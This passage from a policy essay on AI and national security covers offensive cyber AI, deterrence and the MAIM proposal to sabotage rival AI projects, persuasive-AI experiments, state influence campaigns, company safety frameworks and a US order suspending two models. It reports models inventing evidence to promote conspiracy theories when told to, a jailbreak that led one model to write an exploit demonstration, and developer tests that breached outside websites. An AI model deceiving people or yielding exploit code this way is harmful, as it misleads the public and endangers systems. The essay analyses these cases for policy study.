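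Some of the criticism is about what the government has neglected. BISI's *Trump's Cyber Strategy* warns that staff losses at CISA, the civilian agency that helps protect American infrastructure, could weaken basic defences while offensive planning accelerates. In *AI-Cyber Operations*, Bearman (2026) wants the United States to lead in AI cyber operations but argues that government and industry must create safeguards for them.

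America's allies have publicly put more emphasis on defence. On 22 June 2026, cybersecurity chiefs from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that frontier AI would transform attack and defence within months rather than years. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) urges organisations to connect fewer systems to the outside, install patches faster, replace unsupported equipment, control access more tightly and rehearse their response to a break-in. It also tells them to use AI to find flaws and notice unusual behaviour.

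All of this is denial, but the five governments may still consider offence necessary. They were addressing business leaders, most of whom have no legal right to attack anyone. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 proposed a new military command for cyber and electronic warfare that would work with the National Cyber Force, the country's existing offensive unit.

Booz Allen wants the United States to achieve "overmatch", or clear superiority, in both AI attack and defence. The company sells cyber services to the US government and would probably profit if the government agreed. Its tests are good evidence that many models can attack a network, but they do not show that American superiority in attack would discourage other countries from attacking. Booz Allen also recommends a binding deadline for operators of critical infrastructure to prepare, which would strengthen defences without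 threatening anyone.

### Whether offensive operations have worked

Since 2018 Cyber Command has followed a strategy called persistent engagement. Its hackers operate against foreign adversaries all the time instead of waiting to retaliate for a serious attack. The command says that it routinely stops or manipulates the most significant foreign threats, and that its goal is to make cyberspace more stable.

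Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, accept that disruption may impose costs on adversaries but doubt that it will bring long-term stability, though they acknowledge that substantial scholarship supports the opposite view. The strategy has not removed the need for cyber operations. Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber chief, said in September 2026 that requests for them far exceed what the forces can carry out (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). That could mean that commanders find the operations useful, or that the threats keep growing.

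Some disruption works for a while. In January 2021, police in several countries took over the servers of Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals used to spread ransomware. By November it was back. The takeover probably prevented many attacks in the meantime, but it did not deter Emotet's operators from returning.

The best evidence for deterrence is that, as Hendrycks and Khoja observe, no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid, even though the United States has never said exactly what would provoke retaliation. Such attacks are possible, since Russian hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. Fear of the United States may explain the difference, but attackers could fear its missiles and sanctions as much as its hackers.

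Better evidence will be hard to get. A government that decides against an attack rarely announces it, and most offensive operations are secret. Researchers also can't compare the United States with an otherwise identical country that never hacked back. The record supports keeping some ability to disrupt attackers, but it gives little reason to believe a more powerful hacking model would deter them.

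### The security dilemma

A government that builds offensive AI for protection has to consider what its rivals will build in response, because a rival state can react to both threats and preparations. An asteroid, by contrast, cannot be deterred, and building a bomb to stop one will not make it more likely to come.

The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this problem in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). When weapons meant for defence look like weapons meant for attack, one state's precautions alarm the other, which responds with its own. Both can end up less safe even if neither wants a war.

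In an example with invented numbers, two states, A and B, each start with a security score of 10. Building offensive AI adds 1 to the builder's score, after costs, because it helps the builder test networks and disrupt attackers. It lowers the other state's score by 5, because that state now has to fear an attack. If the AI could protect networks but not attack them, and both states could see this, building it would still add 1 to the builder's score but would not lower the other's.

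| A's choice | B's choice | Scores if the AI could be for attack (A, B) | Scores if it is clearly defensive (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't build | Don't build | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Build | Don't build | 11, 5 | 11, 10 |
| Don't build | Build | 5, 11 | 10, 11 |
| Build | Build | 6, 6 | 11, 11 |

When the AI could be used to attack, A does better by building it, regardless of what B does. A gets 11 instead of 10 if B doesn't build, and 6 instead of 5 if B does. B faces the same choice, so both build and get 6, although both would have had 10 if neither had built. When the AI is clearly defensive, both still build, but each gets 11.

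In this example, expecting its rival to build anyway gives each state a good reason to build, but both end up worse off as a result. They could avoid this by agreeing not to build, but only if each could check that the other was keeping its promise. That would be hard, because a government can hide a model much more easily than a missile base.

General AI models make such an agreement even harder. If strong hacking ability comes with strong coding ability, two countries that want the best coding models cannot both give up hacking ability. They could still agree not to stockpile exploits or break into each other's power networks in advance.

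Governments may also struggle to tell whether a rival's AI is for defence. In its budget documents, Cyber Command justifies its AI spending partly by the defensive-sounding need to identify malicious activity and respond faster than people can. But a foreign government that sees its AI budget request grow more than 27-fold cannot tell how much of the money will go towards attacks.

Jervis thought the danger was greatest when states could not tell defence from attack and attack also had the advantage. A state might then feel it had to strike first. Whether AI will favour attackers in the long run is still in dispute. The Five Eyes agencies expect AI to improve defence over time, but warn that it is already making attacks faster and more sophisticated.

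### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests a different aim for deterrence, which is to discourage any country from racing to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

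Proponents of this kind of deterrence argue that a country with sole control of superintelligence could quickly develop weapons that overwhelm its rivals, perhaps including their nuclear forces. If it lost control of the AI instead, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would understand this and would not trust promises of restraint, so they would sabotage a project that seemed close to success. They could do this because frontier AI depends on huge data centres, poorly protected laboratories and a fragile supply of chips. A country that expected sabotage might not attempt the project.

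Under what Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, states deter each other by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. The sabotage could begin with covert operations that spoil a training run and escalate to physical attacks on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such mutual threats may arise by default if sabotage is easy enough. An AI that is good at hacking would be useful for the covert operations, so MAIM gives governments another reason to build one.

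MAIM relies mainly on denial, although its name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. It is meant to reduce *s*, the chance that a bid for superintelligence succeeds. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubted that this would be enough, because a country loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or a rival wrecks it, so it may as well try.

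Suppose a country values winning at 1,000 and continuing would cost 20. Even if sabotage leaves only a 5% chance of success, the attempt has an expected value of 50 before subtracting that cost. To deter the country, saboteurs would have to bring the chance below 2% or threaten punishment with an expected harm of more than 30. A country that feared losing control of its own AI would value winning less and be easier to deter.

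MIRI argues that sabotage is unlikely to be very effective. Developers watch training closely and can restore a saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. In two sets of war games that the essay describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped them. If delay is not enough, a government would have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which makes war more likely.

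Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might avoid the most dangerous methods if those were the most likely to provoke sabotage. This is plausible, but weaker than the claim that no country would dare to try.

Rivals also need to know when to act. In the commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold warns that spies could miss a real breakthrough or mistake ordinary activity for one. A country that buys many advanced chips might only be expanding its cloud computing, for example. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that owed much of its success to better algorithms, which are harder to see from outside than a data centre.

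Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, and that MAIM would reduce it by encouraging inspections. But MIRI finds this circular, because a government would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, yet it needs inspections to tell reliably when to carry out the threat. Mistakes would also be more dangerous if both countries had sabotage plans ready.

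Hendrycks and Khoja propose one fairly clear trigger: a large number of AIs developing their successors without human involvement. Critics object that this might lead to superintelligence too quickly for rivals to respond, or develop so gradually that there is never an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that under most projections rivals would have months or years to respond, and that a vague threat can also deter. If all else fails, early acts of sabotage would warn the other side that it had gone too far.

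That last answer conflicts with another one. When critics pointed out that victims might not know who had sabotaged them, Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters states regardless of who is responsible. This is reasonable for sabotage as denial, but sabotage cannot serve as a warning if the victim mistakes it for an engineering failure or blames the wrong country.

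In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, argues that MAIM reverses the logic that kept the Cold War stable. He says that neither superpower could gain by striking first, because the other could still retaliate, whereas under MAIM each would always be ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works by pre-emption rather than retaliation, but say it only has to prevent a disaster for some years, until countries can verify an agreement.

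Mazarr would rather have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, monitor those projects closely, and make their own societies and data centres harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making AI infrastructure more resilient. None of these measures requires offensive AI. But Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no country suddenly gaining total dominance. He concedes that leaders who expected a sudden leap might still be tempted to attack.

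The two sides disagree most sharply about protecting data centres. Mazarr wants governments to disperse and harden them so that nobody gains by attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that even a thick concrete roof can create a security dilemma, because a rival could see heavy protection as a drastic escalation that would remove the means of stopping a bid for dominance.

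## Persuasive AI for defensive purposes

Governments try to influence what people in other countries believe, and a persuasive AI model could help them. Shevlane and colleagues counted persuasion among dangerous capabilities for reasons like this. Some researchers hope that defenders could use the same skill, for example to talk people out of conspiracy theories or to answer propaganda.

### Informing, persuading and manipulating

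Informing people means giving them facts and reasons and letting them draw their own conclusions, whereas persuading them means trying to lead them to a conclusion the persuader has already chosen. Persuasion can be honest, as when a doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking says so openly and gives only true reasons. It becomes manipulation when the persuader deceives people or exploits a weakness in their judgement, such as panic.

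Someone can manipulate people without saying anything false. A leaflet might list the deaths that followed a vaccination and leave out that just as many people of the same age die in an ordinary week. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) call this paltering, and warn that it is hard to counter because fact-checkers cannot flag accurate statements. Writers can also deceive readers about who they are, even if everything in their article is true.

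### Proposed defensive uses

Most of the research is about conspiracy theories. A believer explains why a theory seems convincing, and the model responds to those particular reasons. Few human debunkers know enough about every theory to do this.

Others want to use AI against foreign propaganda. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) describes a system that writes replies to misleading pro-Russian messages and then improves them. In a simulated experiment, the improved replies weakened the original message more than replies from an ordinary model did. A simulation is only weak evidence of how real readers would respond.

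A third proposal is to draw people away from violent groups. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired ThroughLine to direct users to crisis support if they seem at risk of harm such as self-harm or domestic violence. The Star's *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) reports that ThroughLine is exploring a chatbot for people drawn to violent extremism, and was discussing the idea with the Christchurch Call, an initiative against online hate formed after the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand. Windeler and Rice's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a related plan to test how existing chatbots handle such conversations.

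Finally, researchers can measure how persuasive models are so that others can prepare. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute helped write two large studies of this kind, one in 2025 and one in 2026.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published two experiments with more than 2,000 participants. Each person described a conspiracy theory and their reasons for believing it, then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Some discussed the theory with an AI model that argued against it, while others discussed an unrelated topic, and then everyone rated the theory again. The conversations about the theory reduced belief by about 0.8 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in the other, which are unusually large effects for this kind of research. The effect was much the same two months later.

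In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two further experiments with 2,193 American adults to find out why this works. In the first, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Original version, with an AI told to persuade | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
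| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change made a clear difference. Without evidence, the model used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, which had little effect. But the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, which is more than half of the original effect. The experiment shows that a model can be effective without trying to persuade, but it could have missed a modest benefit from trying.

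In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after the original conversation and by 1.4 points after a conversation on an unrelated topic. Among participants who had leaned towards believing their theory, 23% leaned against it afterwards, so most people became less certain without changing sides. A single message tailored to the person's reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation, so such messages could help reach people who would not talk to a chatbot for long.

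### What makes a model persuasive

Political opinions are a harder test than conspiracy theories, because facts alone often cannot settle them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 models could persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation, and the study compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

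The most persuasive instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, although many people had feared it would be especially powerful.

The researchers also tried two ways of training models to persuade. Training them to imitate successful conversations made no clear difference. The more effective method used a second model that had learned from about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the first model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the second picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model, the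 August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average.

Greater persuasiveness tended to come with lower accuracy. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. People would therefore have heard an average of more than nine inaccurate claims per conversation when the model was told to use facts, and about two otherwise.

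The inaccurate claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce many facts may run out of accurate ones.

Conversations with AI can change people's opinions more than conversations with experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several groups of people in nearly 19,000 conversations. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. After further coaching, the debaters matched the AI only when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did.

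Most of this effect had disappeared when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A defender who wanted to change political opinions would therefore have to keep repeating the conversation. Changes to conspiracy beliefs may last longer, but the 2024 study followed people for only two months.

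### The same model arguing for and against

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested whether AI is better at correcting false beliefs than at spreading them. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for or against it. Automated fact-checking rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

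| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The models were not consistently better at changing beliefs when they argued for the truth. GPT-4o promoted the theories about as readily with OpenAI's standard safeguards as without them. People rated GPT-4o as more informative when it promoted a theory than when it argued against one.

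One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o presented invented evidence, the participant was 99% confident. After a second conversation, in which the model corrected its false claims, the participant was 10% confident. This was an extreme case, but in the GPT-4o experiments where the researchers reported the effect of such corrections, participants on average believed their conspiracy theory less afterwards than at the start.

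Telling GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds. In about 15% of these conversations it did not promote the theory at all, and often argued against it while setting out the facts. The instruction did not clearly weaken its arguments against conspiracy theories. But the model could still mislead people with selected true statements, so checking individual claims would not have been enough to stop it.

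Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 usually argued against a theory when told to promote it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. All these models are now out of date, but GPT-5.2 shows that a capable commercial model can resist such instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to follow them 97% of the time.

The results for sharing were more encouraging. People drafted a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to publish it, though nobody actually published one. Arguments against the theory changed these answers much more than arguments for it did. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe.

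### Whether defenders need a model trained to persuade

For persuasive AI, *r* in the earlier inequality should count only the extra harm that a model trained to persuade would prevent compared with an accurate general model. That is probably very little, judging by the evidence on conspiracy theories. A model told to inform did about as well as one told to persuade, and a model told to be accurate still reduced belief by 11 points.

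Special training would add little to a leading model and could make it less accurate. The method that picked the most persuasive replies reduced the share of accurate claims by about two percentage points in the downloadable models, where it worked best. The loss is small, but false claims are especially damaging in a campaign to correct false beliefs. If a government's chatbot invents evidence against a conspiracy theory, believers can reasonably take that as a sign of a cover-up.

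The case for special training is stronger where facts are not the main issue. People may join a violent group for friendship, status or revenge, and correcting their beliefs might not make them leave. A model that is good at building trust might do better, but the conspiracy experiments give little reason to expect this. ThroughLine's existing approach of directing people to support is also less dangerous, and someone can accept help from a youth worker without a chatbot first changing their mind.

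The best reason to train a persuasive model may be to test what such training can do. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had to build a small, free model to show that it could match a leading commercial one. Such tests need only a few models and consenting participants, and nobody has to release the models to the public. But publishing the methods can help people who want to build persuasive models for other purposes. The researchers made their code and replication materials public, which lets other scientists check the findings but also makes the methods easier to copy.

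Refusing to train models for persuasion would not remove the danger. Every model in the table above could increase belief in conspiracy theories, although the researchers had not trained any of them to persuade. Persuasive ability, like hacking ability, comes partly from general skill, and attackers can leave out an instruction to tell the truth. Restrictions that users cannot switch off may therefore help defenders more than building a more persuasive model.

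### How states have used AI for influence

Most of the influence campaigns that OpenAI has exposed had little effect. OpenAI rates campaigns from 1 (confined to a single community or platform) to 6 (triggering a policy response or other concrete action, such as violence). According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024), none of the first five scored above 2. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a campaign of Chinese origin that tried to turn Americans against new data centres. OpenAI found no evidence that it had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity.

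Two campaigns that OpenAI reported in October 2026 did better. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 and the Iranian one 4. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls them "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines".

According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation, but they also interfered in local politics. During protests in Bolivia in May, they spread a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company said the government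 was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny it.

The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. Few readers commented on the articles or shared them.

The ratings measure how far a campaign spread, not how many people it convinced. Even the Russian campaign's success is weak evidence about persuasive AI, because employees who believed the centre was genuine wrote most of its original material. The operators used AI to support the old method of publishing propaganda under a false name. A more persuasive model might have helped them, but they also needed outlets and staff that people trusted.

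Defenders responded by closing accounts, checking facts and issuing official denials, none of which requires a persuasive model. These measures are slow, and a denial may not reach everyone who heard the original story. AI could help find false stories sooner and draft accurate answers, but a general-purpose model can do both.

The threat could change if more campaigns use AI to talk to people individually, as some political campaigns and covert operations reportedly do already. Even then, reaching people would be difficult. The conversations in the 2026 study of expert persuaders typically lasted 14 minutes, and the participants were online volunteers. If one voter in ten had such a conversation and was affected as much as those participants, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 1.3 points at first and by 0.2 points several months later. That could still matter in a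 very close election if the shift carried over into votes.

### OpenAI's change of policy

OpenAI used to treat persuasion as a possible source of catastrophic harm. OpenAI made it one of four tracked categories in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, tracks three areas of capability, and persuasion is not among them. OpenAI said it would handle the risk in other ways:

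- its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave
- limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying
- investigations into misuse, such as those that exposed the Russian and Iranian campaigns.

There is a reasonable case for this change. A working exploit can shut down a hospital in minutes, while persuasion usually works slowly, through many separate conversations. Rules about how people use a product may therefore suit persuasion better than a threshold for dangerous capability. But OpenAI's rules apply only to its own products, not to a small model that someone has downloaded and trained to persuade.

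Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal of persuasion. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected instead that the new framework no longer required safety tests of models after additional training. In the experiments published later that year, such training could raise a model's persuasiveness more than increasing the computing power for its initial training tenfold or even a hundredfold did. A company that tested a model only before additional training could therefore miss much of its final persuasive ability.

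### Consent, and why there is no patch

A company that hires people to break into its network has agreed to the test and can set its limits, but the people a government or company wants to persuade usually haven't consented. They may not know that anyone is trying to change their minds, and if the method bypasses their judgement, they will find it hard to object.

Participants in the experiments had agreed to take part, and the researchers corrected the false claims afterwards. People running a real campaign might not ask for consent or correct false claims. They would also have to choose which beliefs to correct, and some conspiracy theories turn out to be true. A government might be tempted to target an accusation against itself.

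Persuasion also differs from cyber defence because it cannot permanently repair a weakness. Once Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, an attacker cannot use it against anyone who has installed the update. Someone whom a chatbot has talked out of one conspiracy theory can still come to believe another, although arguing against one theory also slightly reduced belief in others that the conversation had not mentioned. But people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, so a defensive campaign that taught people to rely on chatbots could make them easier for a dishonest chatbot to mislead.

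One reply is that public health campaigns also try to change people's minds, and few people think a government needs each person's consent to put up anti-smoking posters. If the posters are acceptable, it is not obvious why a chatbot that gives accurate reasons to stop smoking would be wrong.

The comparison between a persuasive chatbot and a public health poster works best if the chatbot is as open as the poster. A health department puts its name on its posters, and everyone can see what it wants. Doctors and journalists can check its claims, and voters can punish a government that lies. A private conversation with a chatbot is harder to check, because each person may receive different arguments. The operator would have to say who runs the chatbot and what it is for, and let outsiders examine what the chatbot tells people.

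Persuasive AI may work almost as well when people know its purpose. Participants who knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds reduced their belief by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 in the original version, a difference small enough to be chance. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. This makes it hard for a defender to argue that the campaign must be secret to work.

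Openness does not protect people from false claims, however. In the 2026 study of expert persuaders, the share of inaccurate claims a persuader made had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had lied. People can use a label to decide whom to distrust, but it does not help them recognise which statements are wrong, so somebody else has to check the claims, preferably before the conversations take place.

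Being open about persuasion also doesn't mean people have consented to it. Someone can walk past a poster, but may find it harder to ignore a chatbot that starts an argument in a private message. It would be better to let people start the conversation, as they do when they ask a chatbot whether a story is true, although committed believers may never ask.

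## Who decides for AI capabilities

A company in the United States needs nobody's permission to train an AI model to break into computers. The company decides what to train, judges how dangerous the result is and, for the most part, chooses who may use it. By contrast, a government that wanted to explode a nuclear bomb beside an asteroid would have to find a way around two treaties.

### What company policies require before training

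OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published a policy that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and safeguards for models that cross them. Most of the safeguards apply to releasing a model, and fewer apply to making it more capable.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the clearest rule about development. The April 2025 version requires strong security for the weights of a model at the High level, and safeguards before its release. At the Critical level, which GPT-6 Cyber later reached, the safeguards must also cover development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. In practice, OpenAI's halt in August 2026 covered only the internal work with Astra that fell short of its new requirements.

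In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped the unconditional promise in a February 2026 rewrite, partly because it thought a pause would achieve little if less careful companies kept going. The September 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety review before outsiders get a model that has crossed a threshold. For models that could speed up AI research, it also requires the review before large-scale use by Google's own staff.

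Companies do sometimes hold back, but outsiders cannot rely on restraint that a company can end whenever it likes. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Dario Amodei disclosed a delay in training in November. Two months earlier, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. But a company can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did and as OpenAI did when it stopped tracking persuasion.

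The policies also depend on companies rating their own models correctly. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, wrote that the Hugging Face break-in showed the company had underestimated what its models could do in the real world. McKinney and Python (2026), writing for a digital rights group in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, say that AI developers' tests also breached numerous other outside websites, including one belonging to the Australian healthcare system. The developers did not notice most of these breaches until long afterwards. All the breaches, including the one at Hugging Face, happened during testing, before the release rules would have applied.

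### What governments do now

Government institutes in the US and Britain test many frontier models before release, but in the US the testing is voluntary. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that mainly require companies to explain their safety practices publicly.

Governments also have some say over access. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic were working with government agencies to decide who would get their cybersecurity models. OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, told CNN that the company did not think it should decide this alone. Other businesses also have some say. According to TechInformed, OpenAI planned to reach small hospitals and water utilities through security contractors, who would share responsibility for preventing misuse.

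The US government is also a customer. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 concerns the government's own use of the most capable AI. Ondrejka (2026) praises the memorandum in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*. Buying from a developer can give a government leverage over it. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* reports that the Trump administration labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March, after the company refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models. Three months later, the administration restricted two of Anthropic's products.

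### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order applied inside and outside the United States, including to the company's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not cover American users. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

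The government used export controls, which can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic said the letter cited national security authorities, but did not name a statute. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of these controls to keep foreigners from frontier models.

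The letter gave no details of the security concern either. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work, less capable models found the same flaws, and at least eight other models produced the same demonstration.

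Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. The company said it had never claimed its safeguards were perfect, and that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new frontier models. Anthropic still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

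Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extremely strong.

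The government let some American organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 had been unavailable for 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, including giving government testers early access to its most advanced models and reporting serious jailbreaks quickly. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

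The order probably did only modest harm to defenders. They had used Mythos 5 for only three days, and the order did not affect Anthropic's other models, so those with Mythos Preview could go back to it. Foreign defenders fared worst, because the order was aimed at them and the first organisations to regain access were American.

If Anthropic was right about the other models, the order withheld something that attackers could already get elsewhere. Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, but outsiders could check it, since several of the models were publicly available. The government's reasons and legal position were much harder to check. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute for such controls, exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of government agencies.

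The government can still be right to act quickly. If someone had found a way to unlock all of Fable 5's hacking ability, holding a month of hearings before suspending the model would have given attackers that long to use it. A law could let the government suspend a model immediately but require officials to show their evidence to the company and a judge within, say, a week.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to a statement quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No law required it to get approval before the release. For 18 days, the United States had something close to a licensing system for one company, without published criteria or a clear right of appeal.

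### Outside review of a discovery

Five months later, outside experts reviewed another national security matter involving Anthropic, and the process went more smoothly. On 30 November 2026, the company published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal Claude model. Lattice cryptography protects secrets with mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Governments are adopting it because it is meant to resist quantum computers.

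Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a new attack, a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time as the problem gets larger. For example, if *n* is 1,024, an exponential method might take 2ⁿ steps, a number with more than 300 digits. A quasi-polynomial method that takes *n* to the power of log₂ *n* steps would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps, a number with 31 digits, which is still far too many to carry out.

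A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, assessed the findings in November and concluded that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards based on lattices. It expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to encryption that resists quantum computers. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, said it had also assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

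The reviewers did not have to trust Anthropic, because a computer had checked the proofs. The question they had to answer, whether the attack breaks particular standards, was also precise. Nobody has an equally precise test for whether a hacking model is too dangerous to release.

But the review covered only the discovery. Anthropic had already built the model and set it to work on encryption, and Anthropic published the results. If the attack had broken the encryption that banks use, the company would have held a secret comparable to EternalBlue, and no law would have given the panel or NIST authority to decide what to do with it. The Record reported in December that, according to Britain's cybersecurity agency, US officials had urged a faster switch to new encryption that week because of separate, unpublished findings.

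### Proposals for new rules

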